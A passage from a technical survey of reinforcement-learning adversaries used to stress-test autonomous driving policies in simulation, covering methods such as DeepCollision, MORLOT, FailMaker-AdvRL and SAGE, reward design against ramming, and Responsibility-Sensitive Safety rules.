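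They also compared the chain with random sampling, with a hand-designed scene from a CARLA driving competition, and with an adversary that draws the four numbers independently of each other. Each method had 30 trials on different routes and speeds. The hand-designed scene gave very uneven results because its fixed values suit only some target speeds. The independent version's collision rate was only slightly lower than the chain's, but it needed more iterations to settle, so the chain's main benefit seems to be faster training. Ding and colleagues leave open how to extend the chain to scenes with hundreds of road users.

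In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025) present a more recent generator that lets testers specify the type of collision and the time until it happens, then produces trajectories to match. They trained it on recorded drives that they had altered to create five types of collision.

### Changing the scene while the car drives

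Some adversaries control the whole scene but keep changing it during the run, so they combine features of both levels. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2022) introduced one called DeepCollision in *Learning Configurations of Operating Environment of Autonomous Vehicles to Maximize their Collisions*. It runs in the LGSVL simulator and tests Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, which includes perception, planning and control. The project's code repository lists 52 commands the adversary can send to the simulator, such as starting light rain or changing the time of day. After each command, the car drives on for a fixed period, and the adversary then receives a reward based on the probability of a collision.

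DeepCollision uses *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in state s, and corrects it after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward just received, γ the discount factor and α the learning rate. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state s′. For example, suppose "heavy fog" has a value of 2, earns a reward of 1, and leads to a state whose best action has a value of 3. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, its value rises to 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 2.7 − 2) = 2.17. An action that is harmless in itself can thus gain value because it prepares a later collision. DeepCollision replaces the table of values with a neural network, which makes it *deep* Q-learning. The network's input is twelve numbers, covering the car's position, orientation and speed, the rain, fog and wetness, the time of day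 and the traffic signal.

DeepCollision caused more collisions than random commands, and more than a greedy strategy that takes the best immediate reward at each step. But an adversary that can rearrange the world between one moment and the next can also produce scenes that no driver will ever meet. Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DeepQTest*, set out to fix this with a successor that has 142 commands and several restrictions:

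- A new pedestrian, traffic cone or car has to appear at least 8 m from the ego vehicle and from everything else, and a bus or truck at least 10 m away.
- Traffic lights have to follow the normal order, with 24 seconds of red, 30 of green and 6 of yellow.
- The adversary can't damage a stretch of road while the car is on it.
- The weather follows historical records for San Francisco, and the adversary has no influence on it.

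They also tried three rewards, based on time to collision, distance to obstacles, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Time to collision worked best. That reward is −1 if the shortest time to collision is above 7 seconds. Below that, it rises logarithmically as the time gets shorter, to about 0.7 at 3.5 seconds and 2.3 at 0.7 seconds. Across four roads, four weather records and 20 repetitions, DeepQTest took 10.57 seconds on average to cause a collision that Lu and colleagues count as realistic.

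The 8 m rule does little to guarantee realism. A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs 7.1 m to stop, which leaves the driver less than a tenth of a second to notice a pedestrian who appears 8 m ahead. At higher speeds the car can't stop in time. Pedestrians do step out from behind parked vans, but a careful driver can see the van and slow down.

### Testing several requirements at once

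A driving system has to satisfy many requirements, and a tester who searches for violations of one at a time may waste hours on one that the system never violates. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, propose a method called MORLOT that searches for violations of all the requirements at once. It keeps a separate table of Q-values for each requirement. At every step, it finds the requirement with the highest reward in the previous step, among those not yet violated, and usually takes the action with the highest Q-value in that requirement's table. If the ego vehicle is close to hitting a pedestrian, for example, MORLOT usually chooses its action from the table for pedestrian collisions. After it finds a violation, it saves the run and concentrates on the remaining requirements.

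The tested policy was TransFuser, a neural network that turns camera images and laser-sensor data into driving commands. At the time it was the highest-ranked publicly available system in a CARLA competition. The adversary controls the car in front, one pedestrian, the weather, the fog and the light, but it can change them only in small steps, such as 0.1 for the front car's throttle (on a scale from 0 to 1) or 0.05 m/s for the pedestrian's speed. Nothing can appear suddenly, and extra rules prevent the pedestrian from simply running into TransFuser's car.

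Ul Haq and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of three roads, for four hours per run. The table shows how many of the ten runs found a violation, with random search before the slash and MORLOT after it.

| Requirement | Straight road | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 1 / 5 | 8 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Don't hit other vehicles | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 2 |
| Don't hit pedestrians | 7 / 10 | 3 / 8 | 6 / 9 |
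| Don't hit fixed objects | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Reach the destination in time | 8 / 5 | 6 / 1 | 3 / 6 |
| Obey traffic lights | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 |

The clearest difference is in collisions with other vehicles, which random search never found. In one, the car in front stopped abruptly and then crept out of the camera's view, and the ego vehicle drove into it. Two evolutionary search methods that fix the whole sequence of changes before the run did no better than random search overall. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search space, since a sequence can have up to 2,500 steps. They credit MORLOT's success to its ability to observe the scene after each change.

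MORLOT may not have learned much in four hours. A simulation took five minutes on average, which allows about 48 simulations, or at most 120,000 steps. The weather, fog and light settings alone have more than 100,000 combinations, before counting the positions and speeds of the road users, so most states it encountered must have been new. Some of its advantage over random search may come from how it acts when a table has no information, for instance if it repeats one action while random search keeps switching between actions. A comparison with random actions that each last several seconds would help settle this.

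On two of the three roads, MORLOT did worse than random search at making the car late, possibly because of its reward. As Ul Haq and colleagues describe it, the reward grows as the car gets closer to the relevant object, which for this requirement is the destination. The adversary would then be rewarded for letting the car arrive.

### One adversary for each vehicle

In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024) criticize DeepCollision and MORLOT for using one central program to control everything around the ego vehicle. On a real road each driver acts independently, and they argue that a central controller may make road users behave in unrealistic or even invalid ways. They propose training each background vehicle as a separate driver with its own goals.

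Behzadan and Munir had trained adversarial drivers earlier, in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). They trained cars in the racing simulator TORCS to collide directly with two different driving systems and compared how long each system avoided a collision. Doreste and colleagues want an adversary that also drives well.

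Their experiment uses HighwayEnv, a simple highway simulator popular in reinforcement learning research. Two cars drive on a two-lane road at 20 to 30 m/s, with the adversary in front. Once a second, each car chooses to speed up, slow down, change to the left or right lane, or do nothing. A run ends after 30 seconds, at a collision, or when the ego vehicle overtakes. The overtaking rule prevents the adversary from causing a crash by hitting the ego vehicle from behind. Both cars learn by deep Q-learning, and the adversary starts with a copy of the ego vehicle's network so it can already drive.

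At each step the adversary receives the sum of two rewards. One is a personal reward for driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. The other depends on how the adversary moves relative to the ego vehicle:

- if it pulls away or keeps the same speed, it loses the difference in forward speed plus 0.01,
- if it moves sideways relative to the ego vehicle, it loses a third of the difference in sideways speed,
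- if the gap is closing, it gains 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance between the cars in metres.

The adversary collects reward during the run, for example 0.2 in a step when the ego vehicle is 4 m behind and approaching. A collision adds a bonus of up to a tenth of the reward collected over the run.

Doreste and colleagues trained ten adversaries and tested each in ten sets of 2,000 runs. The ego vehicle collided in 95 per cent of runs on average, compared with 39 per cent when the car in front chose its actions at random. The same ego vehicle had almost never collided with a car that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. In a typical run, the adversary slowed down at once and they crashed after about three seconds. Doreste and colleagues then resumed the ego vehicle's training with the adversary in front of it. In later tests, the ego vehicle never collided because it had learned to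 drop to the minimum speed of 20 m/s and stay behind.

The rewards don't fully explain this behaviour. An adversary that cruises at 30 m/s in the right-hand lane, with the ego vehicle behind it at the same speed, earns about 0.99 per step, or nearly 30 over a full run. One that crashes after three steps earns at most 6.6, including the bonus. The adversary may have learned to crash because deep Q-learning discounts later rewards. If so, the balance between good driving and crashing depends heavily on the discount factor.

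The experiment also doesn't test the objection to central control, because it had only one adversarial car, and a central controller of one car is the same as an independent driver. Doreste and colleagues neither ran a central controller for comparison nor measured how realistic the driving was. Realism may depend more on which actions a controller can take than on the number of controllers. DeepQTest can make a pedestrian appear in the road, which would be just as strange if the pedestrian had its own controller. MORLOT also uses a central controller, but it can only make small adjustments to a car's throttle and steering.

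Central control risks unrealistic coordination. Two cars under one program can brake and change lanes at the same instant to box in the ego vehicle, which strangers on a highway are unlikely to manage. Separate programs that share a reward could learn to do this too, though, and Doreste and colleagues name cooperation between several adversaries as a next step.

### What each choice gains and costs

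Adaptive stress testing gives the adversary agent-level control, but the solver determines whether the pedestrian can react. Tree search returns a fixed list of seeds, so the pedestrian at the crosswalk walks the same path whatever the car does. With deep reinforcement learning, the pedestrian can respond if the car brakes earlier than expected. The aircraft study used a fixed list, but its simulated pilots still responded to the instructions they received. The table compares these two forms of control with the choice of starting values, for one pedestrian at the crosswalk.

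| | Starting values | Fixed action sequence | Reactive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search has to find | about 4 numbers | 600 numbers, or 100 seeds | the weights of a neural network |
| Response to the car during a run | only what the simulator provides | none | at every step |
| Needed to replay a crash | the 4 numbers | the sequence | the recorded actions, or the network and its random draws |
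| New starting position | set the values again | usually a new search | the same network, if training covered similar positions |

A reactive policy has an advantage over a fixed sequence of actions when the starting position varies or when engineers change the tested policy. If the car, the starting position and the random draws are the same in every run, the reactive policy produces the same walk every time, and a fixed sequence would do equally well.

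Crashes are easiest to explain when the adversary sets only the starting values. An engineer can move the pedestrian back half a metre at a time until the collision disappears, then state the fault as a limit, such as "the car can't stop for anyone who steps off the kerb less than 15 m ahead". When the adversary sets 600 numbers, engineers can't vary one thing at a time, because changing the acceleration at step 40 shifts every later position, so they have to work out the cause from the trajectory. MORLOT stores the state along with each action so that they can see what the scene looked like when the adversary made each change.

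Whether the adversary replays fixed actions or reacts to the car also affects how engineers check a repair. If they make the car brake half a second earlier and replay the old action sequence, the pedestrian may avoid a crash only because the car is no longer in the same place at that moment. A pedestrian who sets off slightly later might still be hit. A reactive policy can adjust its timing, so it is a harder test of the repair. But the pedestrian then behaves differently towards the two versions of the car, so a difference in collision rate no longer comes from the car alone.

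## Giving the adversary something to lose

An adversary that chooses its actions step by step can follow the ego vehicle around, but it can just as easily drive straight into it. If the reward depends only on whether the ego vehicle crashes, the adversary usually learns to ram it. Early in training, the adversary moves almost at random, and most of the first crashes it causes are accidental collisions with the ego vehicle. Crashes in which the ego vehicle swerves to avoid the adversary and hits a barrier are much rarer, because they require a particular sequence of moves from both cars. Training makes the actions from rewarded runs more probable, so the adversary first gets better at ramming. Once ramming works nearly every time, no other strategy can get a noticeably higher reward.

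Ramming works against almost any tested policy because it doesn't require the policy to make a mistake. In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi (2019) trained some adversaries with a reward only for making the ego vehicle fail. In a driving simulator, the ego vehicle failed in 98.0 per cent of 1,000 runs with one such adversary and in every run with two. The adversaries also failed in about 98 per cent of the runs.

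Ramming doesn't require a learning algorithm. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compares six elaborate methods with a simple rule-based adversary, which mixes points from the ego vehicle's upcoming path with points from its own original path and joins them into a smooth curve. When the ego vehicle replayed a recorded drive, the rule-based adversary hit it in every scene. Against a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the adversary caused a collision in 66 per cent of scenes, more than twice the rate of any of the other six methods. A high collision rate is therefore weak evidence that an adversary has found a fault in the tested policy.

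Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) warn in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* that generators that ignore natural behaviour produce ineffective tests and misleading safety reports. Their examples are head-on, rear-to-rear and T-shaped collisions. Real drivers also have head-on and side-on collisions, so engineers can't tell from the shape of a crash alone whether the adversary rammed the car, and have to look at how the two cars came to collide.

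Ramming does further harm when engineers use the adversary to retrain the driving policy. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) argues that an unconstrained adversary removes the useful part of the policy's training signal, and the policy then becomes overly cautious. Experiments by Nie and colleagues are consistent with this. In adversarial scenes, a policy trained against the rule-based adversary crashed less often than one trained on recorded traffic (33 against 44 per cent), but it drove about a third slower and completed less of its route on average (50 against 62 per cent).

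### Personal reward

The method that Wachi proposes, FailMaker-AdvRL, gives each adversarial agent driving goals of its own. At every time step, the agent receives

reward = personal reward + α · adversarial reward,

where α sets the value of a failure of the ego vehicle relative to good driving. An agent that rams the ego vehicle collects the adversarial reward but loses personal reward.

Wachi tested this in Microsoft's AirSim simulator, on a coastal road with two lanes in the same direction. All the cars follow the same reference path, taken from a human demonstration. The tested policy, which drives the ego vehicle, is rule-based. It steers back towards the path when it strays and keeps its distance from the nearest car when that car comes too close. The adversaries earn personal reward for staying near the path and driving fast. They earn adversarial reward if the ego vehicle has an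 accident or reaches its destination very late.

This reward alone produced nearly harmless adversaries. The ego vehicle failed in 5.4 per cent of runs, compared with 3.4 per cent when the other car had only its personal reward and no incentive to cause failures. The adversary no longer gained by ramming, and it rarely found another way to make the ego vehicle fail. When it did, it received only one number at the end of the run, with no indication of which action had helped. FailMaker-AdvRL therefore adds three techniques to help the adversaries learn more from each failure.

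*Contributor identification* determines which agents should receive the adversarial reward. Suppose three adversaries surround the ego vehicle when it fails. The program re-runs the scene with each of them alone, and any agent that still makes the ego vehicle fail is a class 1 contributor. It then re-runs the scene with pairs of the remaining agents to find class 2 contributors, and continues up to a chosen group size K. Agents in no class receive no adversarial reward for that run. This takes at most six extra runs with three adversaries and K = 2, but could take 175 with ten adversaries and K = 3. Wachi argues that a small K is enough because traffic accidents result from interactions among a few cars.

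*Adversarial reward allocation* spreads the reward over the time steps of the run, according to how close the agent was to the ego vehicle. Each step receives the share

g(t) / Σ g(t), with g(t) = exp(−β · distance at step t),

where β determines how sharply the share falls with distance. For example, if an agent approaches over four steps at distances of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and β is 2, the shares are 0.10, 0.17, 0.28 and 0.46. The rule assumes that the decisive action happens close to the ego vehicle. If an agent brakes hard far ahead and sets off a chain of events that ends in a crash, most of the reward goes to whatever it was doing later, when it was nearer. Wachi mentions time to collision as a possible alternative to distance.

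The biggest contributor always receives a total of 1, so it gains nothing by staying close for longer. The other contributors receive reward in proportion to their closeness, multiplied by 0.9 for each class above the first. This rewards them for crowding the ego vehicle even if they contribute little to the failure.

The *split replay buffer* deals with the shortage of failures. The learning algorithm stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. If 5 per cent of runs end in failure, a batch of 1,024 samples contains only about 51 from failed runs. Wachi keeps failures and successes in separate buffers and draws a set proportion from each. In a preliminary experiment with simple moving particles, half of each batch came from failures during the first 2,500 runs and three quarters after that. In a batch of 1,024, that is 512 samples and then 768.

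This oversampling also distorts the balance that α is supposed to set. Suppose every run begins with the same move and 5 per cent of runs fail. In an ordinary buffer, the average adversarial reward for that move is 5 per cent of its value in a failed run. In a batch that is three-quarters failures, the average is 75 per cent, fifteen times as much. Early moves then look more rewarding than they are, as if α were larger.

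### What each part of FailMaker-AdvRL contributes

The table shows how often the ego vehicle and the adversaries failed in the driving experiment, as percentages of 1,000 runs.

| Training of the adversaries | One adversary: ego vehicle | One adversary: adversary | Two adversaries: ego vehicle | Two adversaries: each adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only, no adversarial reward | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.0, 2.0 |
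| Adversarial reward only (pure attacker) | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.1, 98.2 |
| Both rewards | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 2.5, 2.9 |
| Both, with split buffer | 8.1 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 3.6, 3.1 |
| Both, with reward allocation | 42.3 | 1.8 | 56.7 | 1.7, 2.1 |
| Both, with allocation and contributor identification | 65.6 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 3.1, 3.3 |
| Full method | 78.1 | 2.8 | 84.5 | 3.2, 3.4 |

The personal reward stops the ramming but makes success so rare that the adversary hardly learns. Better credit assignment (working out which agents and actions deserve the reward) makes up for most of that loss. Reward allocation has the largest effect, raising the failure rate from 5.4 to 42.3 per cent with one adversary. The split buffer adds 12.5 points when the other two techniques are in place but only 2.7 points without them, because replaying failures more often helps little if the reward doesn't reach the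 actions that led to them.

The gain from contributor identification is harder to explain. With a single adversary, there is no other adversary to credit, yet the failure rate rises by 23 points. With two, where the technique ought to help more, it rises by only 12.5. The particle experiment shows the same pattern, with gains of 19 points for one adversary and 9 for three. The re-runs may help by screening out chance failures that don't recur. Wachi doesn't test this explanation and gives one set of figures per method, so some of the difference could also be luck in training.

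The ego vehicle's 78.1 per cent failure rate includes very late arrivals as well as collisions. The adversary failed in only 2.8 per cent of runs. If a collision between the two cars counts as a failure for both, the ego vehicle must have hit something else or arrived very late in at least 75 per cent of runs. In Wachi's published example, the ego vehicle hits a rock, but Wachi doesn't report how many failures were late arrivals. An adversary could make the ego vehicle fail by holding it up. It would lose some of its own reward for speed, but it wouldn't have to risk a crash.

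Wachi uses the adversary's failure rate to measure how naturally it behaves. The rate was 2.8 per cent, about the same as for the harmless car, so the adversary wasn't ramming. But it may not have driven like a person, since a car that repeatedly cuts in with a few centimetres to spare would have an equally low failure rate.

### How α decides whether ramming pays

Wachi gives no value for α, although it determines which strategy earns the most. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the adversary earns a personal reward of 0.1 per step for good driving, or 10 in total. Ramming ends the run after 30 steps and carries a penalty of 5, which leaves 3 − 5 = −2. Provoking the ego vehicle into a crash with something else takes some awkward driving but no collision, and leaves 9. If ramming works 98 per cent of the time and provocation works with probability q, the expected totals are

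- 10 for ordinary driving,
- 9 + qα for provocation,
- −2 + 0.98α for ramming.

Ramming beats ordinary driving when α is above 12 / 0.98, or about 12.2. Whether provocation is ever the best choice also depends on q.

| Chance that provocation works (q) | Ordinary driving pays best | Provocation pays best | Ramming pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | α below 12.2 | never | α above 12.2 |
| 0.2 | α below 5 | α from 5 to 14.1 | α above 14.1 |
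| 0.5 | α below 2 | α from 2 to 22.9 | α above 22.9 |
| 0.8 | α below 1.25 | α from 1.25 to 61 | α above 61 |

The value of q depends on what the adversary has learned so far. In this example, if its provocations work less than about 8 per cent of the time, it does better by driving normally or ramming, whatever the value of α. As it gets better at provocation, the useful range of α widens. Credit assignment can therefore affect whether a suitable α exists, as well as how fast the adversary learns.

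Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), recommend this kind of calculation for any driving reward. They find the indifference point, the level of risk at which a gamble and a safe alternative earn the same expected reward, and compare it with the risk people would accept. They applied such checks to nine published reward functions for driving policies. Seven gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. None of the nine required safer driving than they roughly estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. A tester who borrows one of these functions as the personal reward could end up with an adversary that loses very little reward by crashing.

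Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward that leaves ramming profitable. Their adversary drives on a simulated highway and receives

- 1 if only the ego vehicle collides,
- 0.5 if both collide,
- −1 if only the adversary collides,
- 0 otherwise.

Srinivasan and colleagues describe a personal reward for keeping to a path, but the total reward in their experiment includes only these four values. Reliable ramming earns about 0.5 per run. Provocation earns more only if it makes the ego vehicle crash alone in over half of all runs, and that threshold rises if the adversary sometimes crashes alone. At the start of training, an adversary falls far short of this rate. They report many collisions but don't say how many involved the adversary. Making the second value negative would remove the incentive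 to ram, but it would also make rewarded runs scarce again.

Rewards for good driving can produce strange driving too. When Srinivasan and colleagues trained the driving policy itself, a high reward for speed led to constant acceleration and early crashes. After they lowered it, the car kept switching between empty lanes, so they added a reward for staying in the right-hand lane. An adversary's personal reward needs the same tuning, because odd manoeuvres in a test may come from a badly chosen reward rather than a weakness in the tested policy.

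The adversary can also exploit timing, because most of what it stands to lose is future reward, which shrinks as the run goes on. In the example above, ramming after 30 steps loses the adversary 7 in future reward and incurs a penalty of 5. After 95 steps, the lost reward is only 0.5 and the penalty is still 5, so the α at which ramming becomes worthwhile falls from 12.2 to 5.6. With an α of 8, the adversary would get the most reward by driving perfectly for 95 steps and then ramming the car.

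Discounting weakens the restraint throughout the run. With Wachi's discount factor of 0.95, even a reward of 0.1 per step forever is worth only 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 at any moment. The tester could close the timing loophole by withholding the whole personal reward until the end and giving it only if the adversary hasn't crashed, but the adversary would again have to learn from a single reward at the end.

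Knox and colleagues suggest a check that can expose such loopholes. The tester takes a run with the unwanted behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates the reward for both versions. If the edited run, in which the adversary brakes in the last second, scores lower than the original, in which it rams, the reward is at fault.

### Learning natural behaviour from recorded traffic

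A personal reward describes good driving in a few numbers that the tester picks. Recorded traffic can provide a more detailed standard. Adaptive stress testing penalises improbable actions, but the probability model in the crosswalk study was a hand-chosen bell curve. Hao and colleagues learn their probability model from two driving datasets, NGSIM for highways and INTERACTION for urban roads.

Hao and colleagues start with two standard rules, the Intelligent Driver Model for following and MOBIL for changing lanes, and fit them to recordings of human driving. Because these rules produce rather rigid behaviour, the researchers then train a neural network by *generative adversarial imitation learning*. One network produces driving actions, and a second is trained to distinguish them from human ones. The first is trained to produce actions that the second classifies as human, until its acceleration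 and steering resemble those in the recordings. The adversary's reward combines a naturalness score from the resulting model, called a behaviour prior, with a reward for endangering the ego vehicle. Hao and colleagues report a 44 per cent gain in efficiency over their baseline.

The prior is least reliable when the adversary becomes dangerous, which is also when it matters most. Recordings contain many hours of ordinary following but very few moments just before a crash, so the model has to extrapolate there. An adversary trained against a learned score will tend to find actions that the model wrongly rates as human. Conversely, a model trained on few examples of emergency braking may rate a driver's real panic reaction as unnatural and steer the adversary away from a realistic test.

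Scoring each action separately leaves another gap. If the prior gives a slight drift to the left a probability of 0.1 at each step, each drift looks acceptable, but twenty in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ if the steps are independent. A penalty on the log probability adds up over the run and would detect this, but a rule that only excludes improbable actions would not. *SaFeR* (2026) uses a rule of this general kind. It represents driving as a sequence of discrete movements and restricts the adversary to a region where a learned model of realistic driving assigns high probability, with a separate condition to keep the scene physically solvable. The model accounts for interactions over time, which should make long runs of odd choices less likely, but limiting each choice doesn't by itself limit the whole sequence.

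Real crashes are another possible standard. *RCG* (2025) uses a neural network to turn each traffic scene into a list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar numbers. It then chooses among the adversary's candidate behaviours by measuring how far each one is from the nearest real crashes. This avoids penalising a manoeuvre merely because it is rare in ordinary traffic. However, some real drivers drive into other cars because they are drunk, asleep or on the wrong side of the road, so ramming can score as realistic even though it would reveal little about the tested policy.

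*Adv-BMT* (2025) samples a collision as the last frame of the scene, predicts backwards how the adversary could have got there, and then uses a rule-based filter to discard unrealistic motion. It does not use a reward term for realism. Since every scene starts as a collision, its plausibility depends entirely on the prediction model and the filter. The filter catches only what its rules cover, so it accepts a trajectory that stays just inside every limit.

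### Adjusting the balance after training

With any of these rewards, a tester who wants a milder or more aggressive adversary normally has to change the reward's weights and train again. SAGE, a method by Nie and colleagues, lets the tester adjust the adversary's aggressiveness after training. It starts from a network that predicts how recorded traffic will continue, and adjusts it with *preference optimization*, a technique from language models in which a network learns from pairs of outputs, one marked as better than the other. This replaces training by trial and error in the simulator.

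For each scene, the network proposes 32 trajectories for the adversarial car. A program discards the idea of a single overall score and ranks them in two stages. Any trajectory that stays on the road and avoids other objects beats any that doesn't. Among those that pass, the better trajectory is the one with the higher value of

w_adv · danger − w_real · unnaturalness,

provided the difference is at least 0.2. The danger score is highest for an early collision and small but positive for a near miss. The unnaturalness score penalises harsh acceleration, sharp turns and spinning on the spot.

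Nie and colleagues train two copies of the network, one with weights of 0.9 for danger and 0.1 for unnaturalness, the other with the weights reversed. To get an adversary in between, they average the two networks, parameter by parameter:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_real + λ · θ_adv.

If a parameter is 0.2 in the realistic copy and 0.6 in the aggressive one, a λ of 0.25 gives 0.3. Averaging works here because both copies started from the same pretrained network and have changed little since, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would produce nonsense. In their tests, averaging parameters gave more realistic behaviour for the same level of danger than averaging the two networks' trajectories.

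The tests used MetaDrive with scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. The table shows the share of scenes with a collision and the penalty for unnatural behaviour at three settings.

| Weight on danger | Collisions with a replayed car | Collisions with a learned policy | Unnatural behaviour (replayed car) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.48 |
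| 1 | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.43 |

Raising the setting from 0 to 0.5 triples the collision rate against the replayed car, which can't react, but adds only 2.5 points against the learned policy, where most of the increase comes in the upper half of the range. The method plans the adversary's whole trajectory in advance, from a recording of how the tested policy drove in the original scene, so a policy that responds to the adversary can make the plan fail.

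The unnaturalness score averages its penalty for harsh acceleration over the trajectory, which leaves a loophole for brief, extreme braking. Suppose the adversary brakes at 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage, for half a second of an eight-second trajectory. With the published constants, this adds about 1.6 to the penalty. If the braking turns a near miss with the cars' centres 5 m apart into a collision halfway through the trajectory, the danger score rises from 0.37 to 5. With equal weights on danger and realism, the braking therefore improves the total by about 1.5. It lowers the total only when realism has a much heavier weight, such as the 0.9 in the realistic copy.

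The starting network provides some protection, because its proposals resemble recorded traffic and should rarely include such braking. Nie and colleagues also gave a reward of the same form, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, to two older methods that adjust a trajectory directly in small mathematical steps. Against the replayed car, these methods scored 5.9 and 4.5 for unnatural behaviour, compared with 1.43 for SAGE at its most aggressive setting, and they caused fewer collisions than SAGE did at that setting. The realism penalty in the reward was evidently not enough to keep their trajectories natural.

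In an ablation, Nie and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the method at a time. The results support using firm limits for some requirements. Without the rule about staying on the road, the network learned to take shortcuts across ground where cars can't drive. A weighted penalty for leaving the road reduced the problem, but ranking every valid trajectory above every invalid one worked better, keeping nearly 90 per cent of the trajectories on the map. The ranking rule prevents the reward for a sufficiently dangerous shortcut from outweighing the penalty for leaving the road, which can happen when the penalty is only weighted.

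## Rewarding only crashes the tested car could have avoided

An adversary can drive smoothly, keep most of its personal reward and still cause a crash that no driver could have prevented. Rewards for good or natural driving don't rule this out, because they measure only the adversary's behavior, and avoidability depends on what the tested car could still have done. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures, such as a pedestrian walking into a car that has already stopped. Corso, Du and colleagues changed the reward so that a crash counts only if the car had broken certain driving rules beforehand.

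### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS turns the legal duty of care (taking reasonable care not to harm others) into formulas. No car can be certain to avoid every accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. RSS is therefore meant to produce a car that never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

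The central formula gives the safe following distance. A rear car with speed v_r needs a gap to a front car with speed v_f of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b_min is the least it must brake afterwards, and b_max is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the braking distance of the front car.

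Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m before it brakes and 22² / 8 = 60.5 m while braking. The front car stops within 20² / 16 = 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance would be 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that such extreme assumptions would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set reasonable values.

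When the gap falls below the safe distance, each car must make a *proper response*. During the response time, the rear car may accelerate by at most a. It must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. A car that breaks these rules is responsible for the crash that follows. If both cars obey them, the rear car never hits the front one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this for movement along the road, using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof.

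RSS has a similar formula for the sideways gap. Two road users are in danger only when both gaps are unsafe, and the gap that became unsafe last determines the response. If a pedestrian is already standing in the lane, the gap along the road becomes unsafe last, so the approaching car has to brake. If a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car, the sideways gap becomes unsafe last, and the car only has to avoid moving towards the pedestrian.

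### Counting only crashes with improper driving

For each run, Corso and colleagues calculate f, the share of time steps in which the ego vehicle's response was improper. The adversary then receives

- 0 if the car hits the pedestrian and f is above a threshold f_crit,
- −α − β f if time runs out without such a crash,
- −M at every other step, where M is again the Mahalanobis distance of the action.

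In the end penalty, f replaces the distance between car and pedestrian. Corso and colleagues assume that runs with more improper steps are closer to a crash, so the penalty should shrink as f grows. In the published formula it grows with f instead, which is probably a misprint. With α = 10,000 and β = 1,000, their values for the plain reward, a run with f = 0.3 scores −10,300 and a run with f = 0 scores −10,000.

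Even with the sign corrected, f guides the adversary less than distance does. The distance changes whenever the pedestrian moves, but f stays at zero until the situation becomes dangerous, so all harmless runs get the same penalty at the end.

Corso and colleagues tested the new reward at the crosswalk with one pedestrian. They used trust region policy optimization to train one adversary with the plain reward and another with the new one. They then sampled 1,000 action sequences for each reward and examined those that ended in a collision. With the plain reward, the car was not at fault in most of the crashes. In one example, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the new reward, every crash contained improper steps, and in most crashes they made up more than 25 per cent of the run. They also describe a reward for crashes that differ from one another.

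The reward favours improper steps, so we should expect to find them in every crash. Their 25 per cent share is more informative, because it is about what a car that ignored the pedestrian completely would produce. Corso and colleagues assume that a car can brake at 0.7 g (6.86 m/s²) with no response time. At 11.2 m/s, the safe distance to someone standing in the lane is then 11.2² / (2 × 6.86) = 9.1 m. A car that starts 35 m from the crosswalk and never brakes would therefore drive improperly for the last 9.1 m, or 26 per cent of the run.

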